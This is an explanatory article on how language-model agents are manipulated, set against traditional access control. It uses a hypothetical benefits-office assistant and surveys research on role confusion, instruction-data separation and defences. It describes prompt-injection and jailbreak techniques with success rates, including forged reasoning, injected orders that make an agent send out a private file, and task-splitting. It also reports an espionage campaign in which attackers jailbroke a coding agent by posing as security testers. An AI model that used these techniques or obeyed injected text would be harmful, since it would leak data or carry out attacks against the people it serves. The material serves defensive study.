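# How AI systems that take instructions in natural language can be manipulated, and how this differs from unauthorised access

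## Background: access control and systems steered by language

A language model is a program trained to continue text. Once someone connects it to a mailbox, a database or a payment system, it becomes an agent, and what it writes can send an email, open a file or release money. Because agents take instructions in ordinary language, anyone who can put words in front of the model may be able to change what it does, even while every password and permission works as it should. Manipulation means using the text a system reads to get it to do what those responsible for it would not allow, without breaking any permission check.

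Unauthorised access, the older problem, occurs when an intruder gets past a control, for instance by using a stolen password or exploiting a programming error. Most ideas for preventing it date from the early 1970s, when organisations began to share one large computer among many users. Anyone who runs an AI agent still relies on these ideas.

### How ordinary software decides what to allow

Access control is the part of a computer system that determines which identified party may perform which action on which resource. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, gives fifteen definitions under *access control*. The most common is the process of granting or denying specific requests to obtain and use information.

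Each access decision requires authentication, which establishes who is making the request, usually with a password, and authorisation, which determines whether that party may have what they ask for. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) illustrates the difference with an airline. A reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for his own flights. The airline might withhold that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. The system would then refuse him the list even after confirming his identity.

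Such rules fit in a table, which Lampson's *Protection* (1971) called an access matrix. Each row stands for a user or a running program, each column stands for an object such as a file, and each cell lists the permitted actions, such as read or write. The system refuses any action the cell does not list. Most cells in a real matrix would be empty, so systems store it in pieces. Some keep a list of permitted parties with each file (an access control list), and others give each party a set of unforgeable tickets (capabilities).

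The table only works if the system knows who sent a request. In Lampson's solution, the system itself adds the sender's name to each message. Suppose program number 6389 sends another program the numbers 31, 45 and 9. The receiver gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The sender cannot alter the first number, so the receiver does not have to judge whether the message sounds genuine.

Something must then consult the table every time. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out how, for a US Air Force that wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. A barrier around the machine was no help there, because the person to fear was a malicious user with a legitimate account. The study's answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by any program to reach data, devices or other programs. It had to meet three requirements:

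- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every request.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The systems of the day could not meet the last requirement. One Honeywell operating system, with its supporting software, had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to certify. NIST's current catalogue of security controls repeats the three requirements almost word for word (reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*), but leaves the control out of its low, moderate and high baselines. A reference monitor is a deterministic safeguard because ordinary code makes the check, so the wording of a request does not change the result. Anderson stated that the scheme assumes all users are positively identified at all times.

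Saltzer and Schroeder pictured access control as a wall around each object, a door in the wall and a guard at the door. They conceded that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. Instead, they offered eight design principles drawn from experience, which they regarded as warnings more than absolute rules. Two of these principles matter most for agents.

*Least privilege* means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of permissions that the job requires. Its main benefit is that when something goes wrong, by accident or otherwise, the harm is limited to what the program was permitted to do. Investigators also have fewer programs to examine. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" compares the principle to the military rule of "need to know".

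*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder called this the primary underpinning of a protection system and noted that it requires designers to find a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. They were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since permissions may have changed since then.

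Two of the other six principles come up again with AI systems. *Separation of privilege* means that a sensitive action requires two keys held by different parties, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to trigger it. For example, two people must both give the command to fire a nuclear weapon. *Fail-safe defaults* means refusing access unless a rule permits it. The remaining four principles are to keep mechanisms simple, avoid designs that depend on secrecy, share as little machinery as possible, and make controls easy to use correctly.

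Practitioners have adopted Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles unevenly. In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) counted least privilege and separation of privilege among the staples of information security, but wrote that complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

The inventors of access control understood that the matrix records who may do what, but not why they do it. If a caller with a convincing story persuades the reservation agent to cancel a stranger's seat, the system allows it because the agent has logged in properly and cancelling seats is part of his job. With human staff, organisations handle this through training and supervision, and by hiring people with some sense of when a story is suspicious.

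### How a language-model agent works

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It takes in the text so far, computes which tokens are likely to come next, adds one of them to the text, and repeats. A developer makes an agent by wrapping ordinary software around this process.

The software begins by assembling a text for the model to continue. The text starts with the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that the organisation running the model places before every conversation and usually describes the available tools. The user's message comes next, and the software also adds the contents of any documents the task involves. The model then writes a continuation, which in many current systems begins with reasoning. The continuation ends with either an answer or a request to use a tool, for example to look up a record or send a message, in a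 format that the software recognises. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the text and passes the full text back to the model, which continues it. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. A long task may take dozens of rounds, and the text grows with each one.

So the model's input is one long document by several authors. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and five other organisations, describes it as a single stream of tokens that mixes trusted and untrusted parts. Developers label each part with a role, such as system, user, model reasoning or tool output, which is meant to indicate how much authority the text has. Lampson's receiver could rely on the number at the front of a message because ordinary code both put it there and acted on it. A model, however, has to learn in training what a role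 label implies, and it learns this imperfectly.

Conventional software has a narrow command interface, made up of certain buttons, typed commands and messages from other programs. A letter that a clerk scans into a filing system is not part of that interface, whatever the letter says. An agent's command interface includes every channel through which the model receives text that can change its behaviour, even channels that the designers meant only for information, such as web pages, scanned letters, calendar entries and error messages from other programs.

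Access control still applies to an agent. It runs under an account with a row in an access matrix, and a reference monitor can check each action the model requests before the software carries it out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for this approach, treating the model like any other untrusted program. But choosing the permissions for that row is harder than it used to be. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs at installation. An agent gets its task from a conversation, and the task can change halfway through, so whoever sets the permissions is tempted to grant enough for anything that might come up.

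### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The best-known form of manipulation, prompt injection, got its name in September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was told to translate a passage from English into French. The passage contained an order to write something else, and GPT-3 wrote that instead. Goodside then added a warning that the passage might contain tricks and that the model must not follow them, but the result was the same. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He took it from SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a piece of data as a command. Willison was concerned about products, because companies were already building services on GPT-3 by adding a customer's input to a fixed instruction, and every such service had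 this weakness.

The AI company Preamble had found the flaw earlier. According to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, it reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and published its account that September. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) credits that first report to Jon Cefalu.

Prompt injection is manipulation in which a model follows low-authority text as if it were an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, defines it as a fault of developers, who join their own instructions to untrusted content and then treat the model's response as though a robust boundary separated the two.

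In a *direct* injection, the attacker gives instructions to the system directly. Days after Willison's post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any mention of remote work. Strangers were soon tweeting instructions at it, and Willison recorded that one of them got it to threaten the president. In an *indirect* injection, the attacker has no access to the system but writes something that the system will later read. David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. The recruiter, who is the system's only user, has done nothing wrong and may never see the line.

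A *jailbreak* is manipulation in which a user gets a model to break the rules that its developer trained into it. Typically, the user coaxes a chatbot into giving dangerous advice that it would normally refuse to give, perhaps by presenting the request as fiction. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, whereas in an indirect injection the user is more often the victim. Willison, in an interview with the analyst firm RedMonk, said that people commonly confuse moderation, which means keeping a model from saying bad things, with security, which means keeping an attack from making it leak private data or trigger tools. Jailbreaks are mostly a moderation problem and injections mostly a security problem, but the two overlap. A web page can contain jailbreak wording, and a jailbroken agent with tools can take actions as well as produce text.

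### An example: the benefits office

Saltzer and Schroeder's list of systems that need protection already included government social service systems. In a hypothetical example, a public benefits office has given its caseworkers an assistant built on a language model. The assistant can read letters from applicants, look up case files, and approve payments of up to £500 on an open case. The payment system refuses any larger request from the assistant, and a human official has to decide. This limit is set in the payment system's ordinary code, which the model cannot change.

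The text that reaches the model comes from many people:

| Text | Who writes it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The office's digital team, with its software supplier |
| Request for the day's work | A caseworker, after logging in |
| Letters and enclosures | The applicant, or a friend or adviser who helps; landlords, doctors, employers and shops write the enclosures |
| Case file | Caseworkers, other agencies, and the applicant, whose earlier letters and forms are in it |
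| Tool results | The office's software, which often repeats words that someone typed into a form |
| Reasoning and drafts | The model, working from everything above |

The office can confirm who wrote some of this text. It knows its own system prompt and which caseworker has logged in. For a letter, it has only a name at the bottom of the page and perhaps a reference number.

A caseworker asks the assistant to go through the post. One applicant writes that her cooker has broken and asks for £180 towards another, enclosing a quote from a shop. The software adds the letter and the quote to the model's input. The model's continuation lists the information needed and requests the case file, which the software fetches and adds too. The file shows an open case and no similar payment in the past year, which satisfies the rules in the system prompt, so the model requests a payment of £180. The payment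 system confirms that the request comes from the assistant's account, that the case is open and that the amount is under £500, and it sends the money. By then the model's input includes text written by the digital team, the caseworker, the applicant, the shop, and everyone who has added to the case file.

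## How a language model decides which text to obey

When the benefits office's assistant requests a payment of £180, the payment system checks whether the assistant's account may send it. The model makes no comparable check before it writes the request. It computes the request from all the text it has been given, and how much each author's words affect the request depends on patterns the model learned in training.

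### From text to action

A model first replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding, which it looks up in a table with one entry per token. The word "pay" therefore starts with the same embedding in the office's system prompt and in an applicant's letter. Models also use each token's position in the text, but position doesn't identify who wrote the token.

The numbers then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every position by adding a weighted mix of the numbers at earlier positions. The numbers at one position after a given layer are its hidden state. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split the mix into two sums:

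attention mix = Σ aⱼvⱼ (trusted positions) + Σ aⱼvⱼ (untrusted positions)

Here vⱼ is what position j contributes and aⱼ is the weight on it. In the benefits office, the trusted positions hold the system prompt and the caseworker's request, and the untrusted ones hold the letter. Later layers receive only the total. The model computes the next token from the hidden state at the last position, and this determines whether it goes on to request a payment. Giving every word of the letter zero weight would prevent an injection through it, but the assistant would then be unable to read the letter.

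A language model processes role labels the same way as other text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces these labels to a formatting trick. An early language model given a question might continue with another question. Users got answers by typing "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, and developers later replaced these words with special tokens that their software inserts. Such a label has an embedding like any other token, and it affects the text after it only through attention, and only as far as training has taught the model to use it. Developers also train models to rank the system prompt above the user and the user above tool output. This makes attacks less likely to succeed, but the model learns this ranking from examples too.

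An attacker can sometimes forge a label by typing the marker for a more trusted role into a document. The model then receives the same embedding that a genuine marker would produce. Pant and colleagues count such forgery among the most common injection techniques. Software can prevent it by reserving the label tokens for its own use, but even a genuine label only works if the model gives it enough weight.

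*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, a May 2024 essay on Schneier on Security, compares language models to the American telephone network of the 1960s. Callers could make free calls by playing a 2,600 Hz tone into a pay phone, because the network carried its control signals on the same line as people's voices. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but someone could always imitate them. The problem went away in the 1980s, when a new standard moved the control signals to a separate channel. According to the essay, mixing instructions with data is also what makes language models useful, since people want what a model reads to change what it does.

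### Testing whether models go by labels

A model could learn to rely on the labels, since they are in the text. It could also learn to rely on style, because style almost always matches the label in ordinary conversations. Text under the user label reads like questions and requests, and text under the reasoning label reads like working notes.

When an agent ignores an order in a web page, it is hard to tell from its behaviour why it did so. Training may have taught it that web pages carry no authority, or only that orders of this kind are usually attacks. Ye and colleagues call the first explanation role perception and the second attack memorization. Only role perception would protect an agent against an attack unlike any in its training data.

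They therefore measured hidden states, in experiments that they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their instrument was a probe, a simple classifier that takes a hidden state and estimates some property of the text, in this case its role. A probe trained on real conversations might learn to recognise style and ignore the label. To avoid this, the researchers took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and placed each passage, word for word, under five different labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The resulting 1,250 sequences differed only in their labels, so the probe could learn only what a label does to the hidden states. For any token, the trained probe then gives an estimate of

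P(role | hidden state)

which is the probability of each role given the hidden state at that token. A reasoning score of 85%, for example, means that the probe assigns a probability of 85% to the reasoning role.

The researchers tested the probe on gpt-oss-20b, a model OpenAI publishes for anyone to run, using a short conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct labels, the model's own reasoning averaged a reasoning score of 85%, while the user's questions averaged 3%. The researchers then removed every label. The probe had been trained to detect only the effects of labels, so it should have had nothing left to detect, yet the reasoning still scored 83% (82% in the paper's appendix). When they put the whole conversation under the user label, as if a user had typed all of it, the model's reasoning again had a reasoning score of 85%, and its score as user text was only 2%.

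One conversation is weak evidence, so Ye and colleagues tested four models on 200 real chatbot conversations. They moved the users' messages under the tool label, where an instruction injected through a web page would appear. If the models relied on the labels, the user score should have fallen to almost zero and the tool score risen to almost 100%.

| Model | User score, user label | User score, tool label | Tool score, tool label |
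|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The labels had a small effect. They had even less effect on text in the style of the models' own answers, which kept an assistant score of 85% to 98% under the tool label.

Users and developers had already noticed that instructions in long system prompts have less influence. Ye and colleagues found that a token's system score falls steadily with distance from the start, and that adding more system labels along the way doesn't change this. If a benefits office puts its payment rules at the end of a long system prompt, the model may barely treat them as system text.

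### From hidden states to successful attacks

To test whether this affects behaviour, the researchers built an attack that should work only if a model judges text by its style. They wrote fake reasoning that imitated the target model's own notes and concluded that a harmful request was allowed, then sent it with the request in one ordinary user message. They tested gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5 on a benchmark of 313 harmful requests. Without the fake reasoning, the attack success rate (the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal) was between 0% and 4%. With it, the average was 60%. The rate was above 80% for the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and between 17% and 52% for the GPT-5 models. The attack also worked on GLM-4.6 (92%), Kimi-K2-Instruct (84%) and MiniMax-M2 (74%), which are from other developers.

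The style of the forged reasoning mattered much more than the quality of its argument, which made little difference. Fake reasoning that allowed a request because the user was wearing a green shirt or had a lucky coin worked 60% of the time, against 63% for plausible reasons. When the researchers had another model reword each forgery in normal language, keeping the argument but dropping the note-like style, success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, changing only the clipped grammar to standard prose lowered the success rate by 35 percentage points, and replacing only the phrase "The user" lowered it by 19.

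The probe scores moved in the same direction. The forged text had an average reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. Rewording the forged text lowered its average to 29%. Across 626 attempts with both versions, attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest reasoning scores and 90% of the time in the group with the highest.

The final experiment used an ordinary indirect injection. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden order to send a private file to an outside server. The researchers kept the order the same but wrote 212 framings for it, some of which declared that the text came from the user. They ran 1,000 trials and measured how strongly the order, not counting its framing, registered as user text (its "user score"). The agent sent the file 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% of the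 time in the group with the highest. Framings that claimed to come from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score.

The rewording experiment is good evidence that style causes the attack to work, because it deliberately changed only the style and the success rate fell sharply. The 1,000 trials are weaker evidence because they show only a correlation. Some framings may be more effective for reasons unrelated to roles, although a higher user score still predicted success among framings that claimed the same role.

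Role confusion alone is also not enough to make a model obey. In a separate agent test with 100 web pages, plain injected orders succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Yet the table above shows that user-style text in tool output registers mostly as user text on gpt-oss-20b and three other models. Ye and colleagues think most of the plain orders failed because the models had memorized known attacks, since adding fake reasoning to the same orders raised success to between 56% and 70%.

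They also argue that defending a model through memorization makes it less useful, because a model that cannot identify the source of an order has to distrust orders from every source. If it learns to distrust any order to upload a file, for example, it will sometimes refuse a user who wants a file uploaded. To resist fake reasoning, it would have to distrust text that looks exactly like its own reasoning.

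### Results on later models

The role-confusion experiments used probes on only four models, none with more than 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Several papers from October 2026 tested newer models, with mixed results.

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) ran role probes on Gemma 4 31B-IT and Qwen3.5-27B, with 1,000 conversations for each condition. The probe classified part of the tool output as another role in every conversation with an injection and in none of the clean ones. So these models still assign injected text the wrong role, and a developer who knows the text's true source can use the mismatch to detect the injection.

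In another of the paper's tests, a user quoted the injected passage and asked the model whether he or she had sent it. Both models always attributed it to something other than a tool. When the attacker added a line telling the model to attribute everything to a tool, Gemma did so every time and Qwen 75% of the time. The probe still caught every injection, but an organisation that investigates an incident by asking the agent where an instruction came from may get the answer the attacker told the agent to give.

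*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) found a weaker signal. It rebuilt the role probes for newer Qwen and Gemma models and measured how far untrusted text registered as system text. The results ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 on AUROC, a measure of how well a score separates two groups, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This exploratory adaptation differed from the original in several ways. For instance, it placed the untrusted text in user messages, while Ye and colleagues' agent experiment used tool output.

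*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) poses a more serious challenge. Each test message contained a command, either as an instruction for the model to carry out or only as data. The researchers varied the command's role independently of surface features such as quotation marks. A probe on the model's hidden states distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of about 0.92, even when the link between role and format was the reverse of that in its training data. A classifier that used only the format scored 0.51.

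The newer result suggests that Ye and colleagues go too far when they write that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the hidden states. Models can hold information about whether a command is meant for them, perhaps in a part of the hidden state that a role probe doesn't read, and still fail to use that information. However, the test used commands that the surrounding message clearly marked as data, which is an easier case than text written to imitate a trusted role.

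Probe results need careful interpretation, because a probe may pick up something other than what its makers intended. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studied a different kind of probe, meant to detect attacks. A standard version for Qwen3-8B sorted its usual test cases perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but it also flagged 98% of harmless texts that looked like attacks. Adding clean runs and look-alikes to the training data reduced that to 6%. Ye and colleagues guarded against this problem by using identical text under every label.

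### Measuring separation from the outside

Researchers can also measure how well a model keeps instructions apart from data without looking at hidden states at all. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed the first formal definition. They treat a model g as a function with two inputs, an instruction and some data, which produces a probability distribution over possible outputs. They then take a task s, a piece of data d and an extra instruction x, and compare what happens when x is in each place:

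separation(g) = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

D is any measure of how different two distributions are. A model that simply joined its two inputs together would behave the same way in both cases and score zero, while one that never treated data as an instruction would usually behave very differently and score high.

Nobody can compute this directly because there are too many possible outputs. The paper's practical version uses extra instructions with one-word answers. In one test, the model is asked to classify the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the passage also contains a question about what a group of crows is called. If the output contains the word "murder", the model answered the question when it should only have analysed it. Among the cases where the model answers the question when it is in the instructions, the practical score is the share where it does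 not answer when the question is in the data. The dataset, called SEP, has 9,160 such tests, none of which involve an attacker or a harmful request.

Nine models from 2024 or earlier scored between 13.3% (Phi-3-mini) and 73.2% (Gemma-2B). More capable models did no better. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, compared with 56.6% for GPT-3.5, possibly because stronger models are better at doing two things at once. Gemma-2B's score is less impressive than it looks, because the model answered the extra question only 37% of the time even when it was a proper instruction.

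This first comparison was somewhat unfair to the models because the researchers put the data in the user's message, where models are supposed to follow instructions. When they added a prompt that clearly marked the data and told the model not to follow any instructions in it, GPT-4's score rose to 95.3%. It still failed hundreds of times, and it may have had an advantage because the researchers had used it to help write the dataset. Further training raised the average score of the seven other models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but the share of legitimate extra instructions that they carried out fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. Part of such a gain can come from a model becoming worse at following instructions in general.

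These scores are out of date as a ranking of models, but the definition is still useful. It depends only on behaviour, so it applies to any model, including those whose hidden states are secret. For the same reason, it cannot show whether a model failed because it mistook the source of a text or because it identified the source correctly and obeyed the text anyway.

### Is perfect prevention impossible?

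In June 2026, Pant and colleagues claimed to have proved that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible for a broad class of models. Their argument covers models that meet three conditions:

- Trusted and untrusted text go through the same embeddings and the same layers.
- Nothing that outsiders cannot alter keeps the two apart.
- The decisions that matter, such as whether to refuse or to use a tool, come out of that same computation.

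An ordinary language-model agent meets all of these conditions if no outside check stands between the model and its tools. The payment limit in the benefits office is such a check, so the argument doesn't cover payments over £500.

They say no such model can guarantee *semantic-faithful control*, which requires that two untrusted texts with the same meaning always lead to the same probabilities for every controlled decision. For example, an applicant's letter should have the same effect in plain English, in translation, or with a string of meaningless characters at the end. Attackers have found meaningless strings that switch a model from refusing to complying, so existing models violate this property.

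The proof has three parts. The first concerns how well anyone could work out from a hidden state whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of hidden states to 1 when the distributions don't overlap at all. Any overlap means some errors. The next part is the attention sum from earlier in this section: untrusted text feeds into the computation that makes the decision. The last part is about training. There are endlessly many ways to write the same thing, and developers can train and test a model on only a finite number of them. Correct behaviour on those examples therefore doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

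All of this supports the modest conclusion that training and testing alone cannot certify a model of this kind. The paper's final step, from "the defence cannot guarantee the same decision" to "the decision will differ", doesn't follow. A teacher who marks a hundred sums cannot be certain that a pupil will get every future sum right, but it would be odd to conclude that the pupil is bound to get one wrong.

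The assumption about overlap is also weaker than it may appear. It is obviously true for raw embeddings, because system prompts and user messages both use words like "the". But models make decisions using hidden states from later layers, which also reflect the surrounding text, and the paper assumes that the distributions overlap there too. It supports this with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, where a statistic for the distance between system prompts and user messages rose from 0.61 at the start to 0.91 in an early layer and fell back to 0.76 at the end. However, two groups can have scores like these without sharing a single point, so the measurements don't show that the distributions overlap.

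Semantic-faithful control may also not be the right property, because it requires consistency rather than resistance to manipulation. A model that obeyed every injected order, however it was worded, would satisfy the definition perfectly and still be easy to manipulate.

Even if the proof were sound, it would not show how often attacks succeed. If TV were 0.999998, the best possible error rate would be one in a million. In the paper's own behavioural test, Pant and colleagues tried five types of attack on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused all five. The attacks changed the length and tone of the refusals, but not the decision to refuse. In the role-confusion experiments, success rates for the same instruction ranged from 2% to 70%, and the impossibility argument applies equally to both rates. Pant and colleagues accept that some defences work better than others, and recommend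 using several together.

An organisation choosing a system may find a low measured rate of successful manipulation good enough for sorting post. But a low rate doesn't guarantee that the next malicious letter will fail, so it is a poor basis for trusting the system with actions where a single successful attack would be unacceptable.

### Building the source into the model

Pant and colleagues exempt models designed to keep trusted and untrusted text apart, for instance by processing the two separately or by blocking attention from one to the other. Most of the designs that researchers have tested let the two kinds of text mix, but give the model a signal about the source that an outsider cannot forge.

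*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) separates instructions from data at the level of embeddings. Software outside the model marks each token as instruction or data. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For data tokens, the model groups the numbers in the embedding into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The word "pay" in an applicant's letter therefore has a different embedding from "pay" in the system prompt, and nothing the applicant writes can change that. The method adds no parameters. Developers can apply it to an existing model, but they must then train the model further so that it learns to use the difference.

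The researchers tested the method on six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using ordinary training data without any examples of attacks. Separation scores on SEP were between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points higher than those of standard models that had the same training and clear markers around the data. The models were about as useful as before. On the BIPIA benchmark, the average success rate of indirect injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% for text attacks and from 15.3% to 8.8% for code attacks. On two sets of attacks from the StruQ benchmark, it fell from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. Attacks became more successful in two cases, one for each of the Llama 2 models.

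An older method called ISE adds a learned set of numbers to the embeddings of data tokens instead of rotating them. In the same tests, it made almost no difference on average. Results from probes suggest this is because the difference ISE creates between instructions and data fades in later layers. Probes could distinguish the two perfectly at the start with both methods, but with ISE the difference later fell to about the level of a standard model, while ASIDE kept more of it.

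The ASIDE experiments also help show whether the internal signal itself affects obedience or just goes along with certain wordings, which the role-confusion work left open. The researchers took 1,000 tests with a misplaced instruction in the data and switched only that instruction's embeddings from the data form to the instruction form. The words stayed the same, but the model followed the instruction almost twice as often. The signal therefore affects obedience but does not fully determine it, because models sometimes followed instructions that carried the correct data signal. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an example of the separation they argue for, but labelling text reliably at the start does not guarantee that the model will act according to the label.

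All of these attacks were fixed in advance, but a real attacker may be adaptive, changing the attack after seeing how a defence responds. *Heads of Security* (October 2026) includes adaptive attacks. Its method works on attention instead of embeddings. Each layer of a model has several attention units, called heads, that work in parallel, and the method trains a small gate for each head to control how it divides its attention between trusted and untrusted tokens. RL-Hammer, an automated attack that needs no access to the model's internals, succeeded 97% of the time against gpt-oss-20b, 85% against the training-based defence SecAlign, and 10% against the gated model.

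That is a large improvement, but the method's own developers reported it, and it needs independent testing. The improvement was smaller against an attacker with full access to the model. An attack of this kind, which the researchers had strengthened specifically against the gates, needed about three times as much computing power to reach the same success rate as on the other two models. That may be only a modest obstacle for a well-funded attacker who has obtained a copy of the model. In the paper's tests, ASIDE and SecAlign also made models less useful when prompts included a few worked examples, but the gates did not.

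*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes another design in which the application tells the model where each piece of text came from. Any such design depends on the application identifying the source correctly. That is simple for an email program, where every incoming message is data, but harder for the benefits office, whose case files contain caseworkers' notes next to sentences copied from applicants' letters. The ASIDE tests covered only single exchanges, while an agent may work through dozens of rounds, and its reasoning and drafts repeat what it has read. If the assistant summarises a letter and then works from the summary, someone has to decide whether the summary counts as data.

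Even with correct labels, the letter would still have a good deal of influence, because the assistant is supposed to treat it as data, and that data includes the claims that a cooker has broken and a new one costs £180.

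## How false information steers a model that obeys the right person

Suppose developers solved role confusion, so that the benefits office's assistant could always distinguish the office's words from an applicant's. The assistant would still send £180 to someone with a working cooker if she claimed in her letter that it had broken, because it would be following the office's instruction to help people whose cookers have broken.

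An agent's decisions depend on assumptions about who is asking, why, and whether what they describe is real. The agent usually has only text to judge these by, and the person who wants a particular decision often wrote much of it.

### Rules with conditions

The argument has four steps:

1. Useful instructions usually have the form "do X if C". The office's rule is to pay for a new cooker if the old one has broken.
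2. The model cannot observe C. It acts on evidence for C, which in this case is a letter.
3. Someone other than the author of the rule supplies the evidence.
4. That person can therefore trigger X, whether or not C is true, without giving the model any instruction.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the letter should change the assistant's estimate. If C is the claim that the cooker has broken and E is the arrival of the letter, then

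P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)] × [P(C) / P(not C)]

The left side is the odds that the cooker has broken, given the letter. The first fraction on the right is the probability that someone with a broken cooker would send such a letter, divided by the probability that someone with a working one would. Few people lie about a broken cooker, so across all applicants this fraction is large and it makes sense to pay. But someone who has decided to cheat will send the letter whether or not their cooker is broken, so for that person the fraction is 1 and the letter gives no information about the cooker. The assistant doesn't know which applicants are cheating, and a more convincing letter doesn't help much, because a cheat can write one too.

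Evidence that the applicant doesn't control would help, such as the office's own payment records or a phone call to the shop. The office could also drop the condition, but then the assistant would have to pay everyone who asks or nobody.

### Four kinds of false premise

The simplest lie is about identity. The office may allow its assistant to give an applicant's new address to a hospital social worker who is arranging care, but anyone can write a letter and pretend to be one.

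The person may also be who they claim to be but lie about the purpose of a request. A caseworker who has logged in correctly tells the assistant that he needs an applicant's address for a fraud check, when he means to pass it to the applicant's abusive former partner. Authentication has worked, and caseworkers make such requests every day.

Splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts may not require a lie. On Monday, someone at the office asks the assistant for a list of applicants who live alone. On Tuesday he asks which applicants are in hospital, and on Wednesday he asks for some addresses, which gives him a list of empty homes. If the assistant handles each request in a separate conversation, it never has the evidence that would reveal the plan. It relies on the false, unstated premise that each request is complete in itself.

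Finally, false facts can change the details of an action that the model was right to take. A request to use a tool contains arguments, which for a payment include the amount and the account to pay. Suppose the cooker really has broken, but a thief writes to the office in the applicant's name with new bank details. The assistant correctly decides to pay £180, which is under the £500 limit, but enters the thief's account number.

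Some defences against prompt injection deliberately leave out attacks that use false information. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, use one model to read untrusted text and another to choose actions. The first can pass the second only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, so an attacker's sentences never reach the model that acts. In their online shopping agent, the first model turns each customer review into two whole numbers, one of which rates how strongly the review supports the product, from 0 to 10. This conversion removes any order hidden in a review, and the success rate of injections fell to zero in their tests. However, a fake review that praises a bad product still gives the second model a high score for that product.

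Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude "incorrect/bogus inputs" from their threat model because such inputs don't change the agent's underlying task. That is a reasonable way to define a research problem, but an organisation that reads of a zero attack success rate needs to know that the rate doesn't cover false information.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* aims more broadly to block prohibited actions whatever their cause. A £5,000 payment would then fail whether the assistant requested it because of an injected order, a lie or its own mistake. But the £180 payment is permitted, so this approach wouldn't block it. The paper acknowledges that enforcing a policy doesn't establish that the policy captures what people intended.

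### An espionage campaign presented as security testing

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, an account of a hacking campaign that its own product, Claude, had largely carried out. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.

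The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved major steps, such as moving from surveying a network to breaking into it. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and its human operator spent two to ten minutes.

The hackers were the users, so Claude was obeying the people it was supposed to obey. But Anthropic had trained it to avoid harmful behaviour, so the hackers needed a jailbreak. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told the model that it was taking part in defensive testing. Such firms do break into computer systems, and may type the same commands as a criminal. The difference is that they have the owner's permission, which a model cannot confirm from the conversation alone.

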